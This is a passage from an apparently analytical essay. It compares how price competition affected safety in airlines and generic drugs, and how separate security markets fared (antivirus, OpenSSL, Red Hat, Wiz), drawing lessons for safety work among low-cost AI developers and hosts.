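The accident data alone are too sparse to establish that small and large airlines differ. The incident data show a difference, but they depend on what airlines choose to report. Rose suggests that large airlines may be able to raise money more easily, or that the public and regulators may watch them more closely. If access to money protected the large airlines, it should protect Anthropic and Google too. But if close scrutiny protected the airlines, the leading AI developers would have less of that protection, because they get much less scrutiny.

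Rose's results are consistent with the theory that a company needs a profit margin for its reputation to be worth protecting, but a shortage of cash would explain them equally well. Rose had no adequate data on airlines' safety spending and had to infer their safety effort from accidents.

Later work complicates the link between profit and safety. BYU News reports on a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline that narrowly misses a financial target may be the most tempted to cut spending on safety. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) studied lost baggage and delays rather than accidents. It found that service got worse when airlines were in financial distress but was better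 in bankruptcy than in distress.

The effect Rose estimated is also small compared with the general improvement in airline safety. If deregulation had lowered every airline's margin by 7.6 points (an invented figure), Rose's estimate implies that the accident rate would have been about 8% higher as a result. Without the lower margins, the rate would then have fallen 57% instead of the actual 54%. An effect of that size is easy to miss in an industry's totals, and cheap rivals could have a similar hidden effect on AI developers whose safety work is improving for other reasons.

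### What kept airlines safe

The government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. That year it also tightened the rules for small commuter airlines, requiring better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, the causes the new rules addressed. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

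The FAA can also ground an aircraft. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its stock-market value within four days. It lost about another 10% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the whole fleet. Rose thinks investors may have reacted more to what the regulator might demand than to the damage to the company's reputation.

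Insurance made accidents expensive for the airline at fault. After a crash caused by pilot error, the extra liability premiums over the next five years came to about 90% of a normal year's premium. Higher insurance costs accounted for a third to a half of the fall in the airline's market value.

Passengers reacted only weakly to crashes. After another DC-10 crashed in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 in the next two weeks avoided it, but within eight weeks bookings were back to within 10% of their old level. Studies of 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985 suggest that the airline involved lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, though this estimate could be due to chance. Rose points out that a weak reaction is hard to interpret. Passengers may be ignoring safety, or they may reasonably think that one crash is little evidence against an airline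 that has always been careful.

Regulation seems to have done more than customers to make flying safer, although better technology helped throughout. MIT News reports that Arnold Barnett, who has studied airline deaths for decades, credits extensive training, the work of regulators and accident investigators, and equipment such as collision-avoidance systems. Passengers in the countries with the worst records were still 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–22 as passengers in the countries with the best.

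Cheap fares also saved lives because people flew instead of driving. One study estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose finds this implausibly large, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which exceeds the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. Cheap AI could have a similar benefit where it replaces something more dangerous, but comparing models' safety scores would not measure that benefit.

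### Generic drugs and the price of quality

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that other companies may make, usually because the patent has expired. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that the copy is equivalent to the original before it goes on sale. Ball (2025), a professor of operations management who testified to the US Senate, explained that this check isn't enough because one factory may make the drug with trained staff and good equipment while another uses poor raw materials and badly calibrated machines. Hardly any buyers can tell the difference, so the factories compete on price.

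An FDA-led task force examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) describes them as mostly old and cheap. The typical drug had first been approved almost 35 years earlier, and the median price of the pills and capsules was $2.27 each. Manufacturing quality problems caused about 62% of shortages, according to the breakdown in FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality*.

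The task force concluded that the market doesn't reward manufacturers for managing quality well. All must meet a legal minimum, but some go further by monitoring production more closely or keeping spare capacity in case a machine fails. Buyers have little information about any factory's quality and often can't tell which factory made a drug, so they have no basis for paying a careful manufacturer more. Some contracts let a group of hospitals drop a supplier as soon as a rival offers a lower price. Manufacturers therefore keep investment in quality low until something goes wrong and production stops.

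This is close to what economic theory predicts when buyers can't see quality, but the evidence has gaps. Some of it came from manufacturers, who would benefit from higher prices. A shortage is also different from an unsafe drug. If a factory stops production because it can't meet the legal minimum, the minimum has worked, although going without treatment may still harm patients.

### Do cheaper factories make more dangerous pills?

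Noh, Gray and colleagues looked for direct harm to patients in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025). The FDA keeps factory locations confidential, so they worked them out from a database of drug labels. They matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, their sample had 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 from advanced economies, mostly the United States. Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025) gives the study period as 2009 to 2018.

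According to the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, the Indian drugs had 54% more reports of severe adverse events (hospitalisation, disability or death) after adjustment for sales volume and other factors. Older drugs accounted for the whole difference. Noh's team take this as a sign of cost-cutting, since prices fall and competition grows as a drug ages. But age is only an indirect measure of price pressure, and the American factories faced falling prices too.

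Advance notice of inspections is another possible explanation. The FDA usually arrives unannounced at American factories but has given Indian ones weeks or months of notice. ScienceAlert mentions an Indian manufacturer caught shredding documents the night before an inspection. In a working paper, Ball and colleagues compared announced and unannounced inspections of the same Indian factories and found that the odds of the worst result were nearly 3.5 times as high for the unannounced ones. If 11% of announced inspections ended with that result, about 30% of unannounced ones would.

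The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drugmakers, called the study "ill-researched". According to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025), it objected that the reports don't establish that a drug caused the harm, that several people may report the same event, and that the database doesn't show how many people took each drug. It also said that the share of Indian inspections with the worst result had fallen from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024. The study's adjustment for sales partly answers the objection about patient numbers, and duplicates would affect the comparison only if they were more common for Indian drugs. The objection about cause is stronger. Dinesh Thakur, a public health activist, replied that the FDA trusts the same reports enough to base recalls on them, but a report that justifies investigating one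 drug isn't enough to prove why two groups of drugs differ.

Laboratory tests are more reassuring. For the FDA, Fisher, Viehmann and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*, tested 252 samples from around the world, and all of them met American standards for dose and for how well they dissolved. The team had chosen drugs that are hard to make and had a history of complaints. Still, if 1% of products were substandard, 252 random samples would have about an 8% chance of including none. The tests also covered only two aspects of quality, and the samples date from 2015 or earlier. Some generics from India, Europe, Canada and the United States fell below a benchmark for consistency, while no brand-name group did. Fisher's team concluded that a drug's region alone is a poor guide to its quality.

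Quality can be far worse where regulators are weaker. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* examined medicines on sale in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. It compared generics from the four countries that supplied the most samples, excluding countries with the strictest regulatory systems. Between 15% and 29% of these generics were substandard, but prices were similar, so buyers couldn't have used price to judge quality.

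### Where AI models fit

Four features help explain why the two industries fared differently. AI has two columns in the table, one for a chatbot's everyday mistakes and one for a model's help with a serious crime, because the two differ on all four features.

| | Airlines | Generic drugs | AI: everyday errors | AI: help with serious crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers see safety? | Partly, from accident records | Hardly at all | Partly, by testing the model on their own work | Only through specialist tests |
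| How soon do failures show? | At once, in public | Slowly, and they are hard to trace | Quickly if they are common | Late, and perhaps never traced to the model |
| Who bears the harm? | Passengers, crew and the airline | Patients | The deployer and its customers | Mostly outsiders |
| Does a regulator set a floor? | Yes, and it can ground aircraft | Yes, but with weaker inspection abroad | Few rules specific to models | Mainly for the largest models, in the EU and California |

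Buyers can learn more about an AI model than about a pill. They know its name and can test it themselves, and government testers publish results for particular models. The hosts of an open-weight model are more like drug factories, because they all offer nominally the same product but its quality can vary, as Lindy found.

Quality ratings might help. When Ball and colleagues showed consumers and pharmacists drug labels with a country and a quality score, participants preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. But the choices were hypothetical, and they concerned medicines people would take themselves, not products that might harm strangers. Large buyers could also insist on outside vetting. In *Tiered manufacturing of pharmaceuticals as a commercial determinant of health*, one Indian regulatory specialist says that such demands often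 change manufacturers' behaviour faster than regulation does. A government or a big cloud company could make similar demands of AI developers and hosts.

Customers complain about everyday AI errors, so these become known quickly, much as airline accidents do. Misuse can be harder to discover than a bad drug. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may leave no record that anyone else can examine, so neither the developer nor its rivals can learn from the failure as airlines learn from a crash investigation.

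The legal minimum for safety is weaker for AI than for airlines or generic drugs. Many low-cost models have been too small for the EU's and California's main safety duties to apply. A new airline or drug factory, however small, needs approval before it can serve American customers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Low-cost airlines buy regulator-certified aircraft from the same few manufacturers as their more expensive rivals, so much of their safety is in place before they cut any costs. A low-cost AI developer, however, trains its own model and decides how much safety work to do. Airlines are therefore a better comparison for companies that host or deploy someone else's model than for companies that build a low-cost one.

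Nearly everyone who buys a plane ticket or a blood-pressure pill wants it to be safe, but some people want an AI model because it will help them hurt someone. Better information about safety would lead those users to the least safe model. Airlines and generic drugs also provide little evidence about how price competition affects harm to people who don't use the product, because most victims in both industries are users.

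Regulators and drugmakers can also withdraw unsafe products that are already in use. The airline regulator grounded every American DC-10, and drugmakers can recall a bad batch. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it, so its safety depends more on testing before release.

A new drug usually has years of patent protection before generic copies drive down its price, which gives its developer time to recover the cost of research and testing. AI developers have no such period, and low-cost rivals often match a new ability within months, while the leading developers are still paying for safety research on the next model.

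## Antivirus, open-source software and cloud: when separate security sellers appeared

While airlines and drugmakers have to make their own products safe, computer users have often bought protection from a separate company, as a deployer of a cheap AI model might. Some of these sellers lasted for decades. Antivirus companies survived after Microsoft began giving away a competing product, though largely by selling other things. Red Hat built a big business selling updates and support for free software. But the people who maintained OpenSSL, which encrypted much of the web's traffic, received almost nothing for checking its code.

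### Antivirus after Microsoft's free product

Most cheap personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, and people used to regard its built-in protection as very weak, according to the CMA's *Provisional findings* (2022). The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, was examining a merger between the owner of Norton antivirus and its rival Avast. Companies like these had sold the protection that Windows lacked. Gartner estimated that sales of consumer security software were $3.9bn in 2009, about a quarter of the $14.8bn market for all security software, the Deccan Herald reported.

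Microsoft first tried to sell protection through a subscription product, OneCare, but it failed to catch on, according to McDougall's *Microsoft Offers Free Security Essentials* (2009). In September 2009 Microsoft replaced it with a free program, Security Essentials, which its announcement said was for people who were "either unwilling or unable to pay" (Microsoft, 2009). Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft steps into free AV market* (2009) reported that some commentators expected the move to put the antivirus industry out of business, while others called the program inadequate.

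The free program took a long time to become a serious rival. Microsoft built a version called Defender into Windows 8 in 2012, but until 2015 it missed 15% of malicious software in tests by the German laboratory AV-Test. Defender caught all of it by the end of 2017, eight years after Security Essentials came out, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyeliminuje producentow antywirusow*. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by NortonLifeLock inc. of Avast plc* (2022) noted that many consumer advice sources by then rated Defender as equal in quality to paid products.

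Independent sellers came under pressure well before Defender caught up. Gartner (2014) reported that consumer antivirus had become a commodity and that sellers faced growing pressure on prices. Symantec, which then owned Norton, earned $3.75bn from security software in 2012 and $3.35bn in 2015, while the whole market grew from $19.0bn to $22.1bn. Customers were still buying security from separate companies, but they were buying different kinds. Gartner (2016) found that sales of consumer products fell 5.9% in 2015, the sharpest fall of any segment, while sales of tools that collect and analyse companies' security records rose 15.8%.

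Antivirus was very profitable even in decline. Symantec's consumer business had an operating margin of 53% in its 2015 financial year, according to StatementDog's transcript of an earnings call. One reason is that customers rarely leave. Many sellers discount the first year and then charge much more, yet Norton's owner kept 85% of its customers each year in 2020 and 2021. At that rate, 44% would still be paying after five years. An add-on seller can therefore keep earning revenue long after new buyers have a good free alternative, so strong sales at an AI security company would be weak evidence that its product still fills a gap.

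Other sellers gave away a basic product and charged for extras. Avast had over 435m users and revenue of about £684m, or roughly £1.57 per user. Norton's owner had about 80m users and revenue of £2bn, or £25 per user. Free antivirus can protect many people without earning much from each.

Norton and Avast also added private internet connections and identity theft protection, which they sold in bundles with antivirus. Symantec reported flat consumer revenue for its 2017 financial year even though it had bought LifeLock, an identity protection company, so revenue from its older products was presumably shrinking. Revenue at Norton's owner, now called Gen, grew 4% in its 2025 financial year, according to Quartr's *Gen Digital (GEN) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and 27% to $5bn in the next, according to Quartr's *Gen Digital (GEN) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Much of the jump probably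 came from MoneyLion, a financial services company that Gen had just bought.

There are also fewer independent companies. Norton's owner bought Avira in 2021 and Avast in 2022. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, allowed the Avast deal partly because Microsoft had become a strong competitor, although Norton, Avast and McAfee together already had about three-quarters or more of paid sales in Britain.

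### Whom antivirus protected

A virus can make a home computer send spam to strangers, as Associated Press' *Microsoft to release free antivirus PC software* (2009) pointed out. The computer's owner might hardly notice and has little reason to pay to prevent it. Antivirus software also gave strangers some protection, but only when the owner installed it. After two decades of commercial antivirus software, Microsoft still thought too many people had none.

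Microsoft told the CMA that Windows had to be secure to compete with other operating systems, which gave it a reason to protect even people who wouldn't pay for antivirus. KnowBe4's *Why Is Windows Defender The World's No. 1 Antivirus* says Defender is the main antivirus on more than half a billion devices. KnowBe4 may have reason to overstate this, since it sells security training and urges companies to spend their antivirus savings on it, but even a much lower figure would exceed Norton's 80m users. Protection that came with the operating system reached people who hadn't bought it separately, and default AI filters might likewise protect deployers who wouldn't buy their own.

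Spending more on antivirus wouldn't necessarily have been the best way to protect the public. In 2012, a study led by the University of Cambridge recommended that society spend less on antivirus and more on policing the internet, because a few gangs were behind many incidents. Clayton (2020), one of its authors, put the costs at about $100 a person for defence and 10 cents for cybercrime in the narrow sense. Older kinds of fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars a person. Some of the defence spending must have prevented crime, so the low losses don't prove that it was wasted. But customers can't pay an antivirus company to get gangs arrested, even if the arrests would be worthwhile.

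### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their users. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a two-year-old flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys.

That month, Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, described its finances in an essay carried by Zeus News. The OpenSSL Software Foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. It charged $250 an hour for its developers' work, so a year of donations would have paid for eight hours. Its total revenue never reached $1m a year, and most of it came from companies that wanted a particular feature or certificate. These contracts rarely paid for code review or security improvements. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full-time. Marquess told CNN that the whole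 team's work added up to perhaps two full-time jobs, according to a story reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list.

OpenSSL was short of people as well as money. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out, because so few people knew the code well enough. More funding might not have caught Heartbleed. Marquess pointed out that big companies, governments and academic researchers had all used or studied the code without reporting the flaw. But they had also left its routine upkeep to a handful of people, and he thought the project needed at least six working full-time.

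The public responded to Heartbleed with about 200 donations in a week, totaling $9,000. Companies then pledged far more to a new fund, the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon each promised $300,000 over three years, according to LXer, which comes to $2.1m. The fund also supported other projects, including a $60,000 grant to Werner Koch, who maintained widely used email encryption software, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

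| Period | Main source of pay for full-time work on OpenSSL | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | Contracts for particular features and certificates | 1 |
| Three years after Heartbleed | Industry fund | 2 paid by the fund |
| 2023 | Just over 70 support contracts | 8 |

The industry fund didn't last. OpenSSL (2023) said the project had always expected it to be a stopgap, and that sponsorship since then had been too small and unstable to hire people. Support contracts became the main source of income in 2020, and by 2023 they paid for eight full-time consultants, more than Marquess had asked for. Companies buy these contracts to get help with old versions of OpenSSL or to use its certificate for a US government encryption standard in their own products. They aren't paying for code review, but the income also supports general development.

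This model also has weaknesses. Demand rises when companies need help moving off an old version and may fall once they have moved. *Using Conway's Law for good* (jlericson, 2025) argues that the fund left OpenSSL with the problem of keeping its experts. In a separate count, OpenSSL (2023) found that people paid by their employers to work on the project wrote most of its code, so it also depends on those employers' priorities. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024) still described money from sponsors and donors as critical.

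Other projects had the same problem but no famous disaster to attract money. A column in ACM Queue called computer security "a game you can win only by losing first".

### Why Red Hat could charge for free software

Red Hat sells subscriptions to its own version of Linux, a free operating system. Its revenue was about $1.5bn in the financial year that ended a few weeks before Heartbleed became public. Companies could download CentOS, a nearly identical free copy, but many preferred to pay for tested updates, up to ten years of support for each version and somebody to call when a server failed. IBM bought Red Hat for $34bn in 2019.

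Red Hat's Linux included OpenSSL, so customers paid Red Hat for security updates to software whose own maintainers received almost no donations. Red Hat spent some of that money on work everyone could use, since its engineers wrote a good deal of Linux itself, but it didn't have to fund every free program it distributed. Similarly, companies that host open-weight AI models can charge customers without having to fund the developers' safety work.

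A company could try to copy Red Hat by selling AI deployers tested versions of an open-weight model, with fixes for newly discovered faults. This would be harder than maintaining ordinary software, because a programmer can often repair a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, while a company that retrains a model to resist a new jailbreak has to check that it hasn't damaged the model in other ways.

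### Cloud companies and their customers' mistakes

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers and storage, and split the security work with their customers under what they call "shared responsibility". The cloud company protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that isolates customers from one another. The customer decides who can open its files and which of its machines are open to the internet. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine also has to install security updates.

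Customers make mistakes with these settings, so their data can leak even when the cloud company has met its own obligations. In 2019 an attacker got past a badly configured firewall at the American bank Capital One, obtained credentials that gave wider access than the firewall needed, and copied data from Amazon's storage service on about 106m people, many of whom had only applied for a credit card. Capital One paid an $80m fine and later $190m to settle a class action, together about $2.55 for each person affected. It had other costs, but the fine and settlement alone gave it only a modest reason to prevent harm to each applicant.

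Wiz, founded in 2020, makes software that looks for such mistakes. It connects to a company's cloud accounts and searches for dangerous combinations, such as a machine that is reachable from the internet, has a known flaw and can open a customer database. Each cloud company sold its own security tools, but a business that rented from several of them could use Wiz to check all its accounts in the same way.

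*Google closes $32B Wiz deal, its largest acquisition ever* (Techzine, 2026) reports that Wiz turned down $23bn from Google's parent company in 2024 after the two sides failed to agree on whether Wiz would remain a separate unit. Google agreed in March 2025 to pay $32bn and completed the purchase on 11 March 2026. Wiz had passed $1bn in annual recurring revenue by the time Google bought it, according to *Google Finalizes $32B Acquisition of Wiz to Strengthen Cloud and AI Security* (The National CIO Review, 2026), and at $1bn the price was 32 times that revenue.

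Google has promised that Wiz will keep supporting customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition*. It has good reason to keep this promise, since much of Wiz's value comes from working on rival clouds. But Google could release new Wiz features on its own cloud first, much as OpenAI could favour its own models in Promptfoo's tests. Wiz's product has lasted so far, but the company was independent for only about six years.

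### What a lasting market seems to need

A separate security market plausibly lasts longer when the maker of the main product leaves a security gap, the buyer bears the loss if nobody fills it, the security product works with several makers' products, and those makers are slow to include something similar. OpenSSL's history suggests that it also helps if the seller can withhold the benefit from people who don't pay.

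| Condition | Antivirus | Review of OpenSSL's code | Red Hat's support | Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker leaves a gap | Yes, until about 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer bears the loss | Partly; spam hits strangers | Partly; every user is exposed | Mostly | Partly; leaks hurt the people in the data |
| It works across makers | Barely; most customers use Windows | Yes | Yes, on many makers' computers | Yes |
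| Makers are slow to include it | Yes | Yes | Partly; Amazon has offered its own Linux since 2010 | Yes |
| The seller can exclude people who don't pay | Yes | No | Yes, from support | Yes |

OpenSSL did well on the first four conditions but still had almost no money for code review. A bank that paid for a review would have made every other bank's website safer too, so each could wait for somebody else to pay. Support contracts, which mainly help the companies that buy them, eventually paid for a full-time team.

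Antivirus shows that separate security sellers can appear even when their products don't work across several companies' platforms. Avast told the CMA that Windows ran about 90% of laptops and desktops in most countries, so antivirus sellers depended heavily on Microsoft's product. That probably made them more vulnerable when Microsoft improved Defender. Wiz had customers on several clouds, so no single cloud company could replace it just by improving its own tools.

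Cloud companies have also been slow to make their default settings safer. Amazon launched its main storage service in 2006 but did not block public access to all new storage by default until 2023. A cloud company that makes its settings stricter may break customers' software, while customers bear most of the loss from careless settings.

These are all well-known cases, and security companies that failed early are easier to overlook. So the conditions are a reasonable guide to what helps a market last, but not to how likely a new market is to last.

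Sellers of basic AI filters meet most of the conditions, since one filter can work with many models and protect the companies deploying them from their own losses. But free alternatives arrived much sooner than they did for antivirus. Meta released its first Llama Guard filter about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and big cloud companies already bundle filters with other services. Independent sellers may therefore have only a few years before they must move to other products, as Norton did. Companies that monitor AI agents across several developers' models look more like Wiz, and may last longer or attract a similar buyer.

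Research into catastrophic AI risks is more like reviewing OpenSSL's code. If a researcher published a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, everyone would be safer whether or not they had paid for it, so no add-on seller could charge all the people who benefited. Companies did pay for work on OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but waiting for an engineered pandemic to prompt funding for this research would do far more harm.
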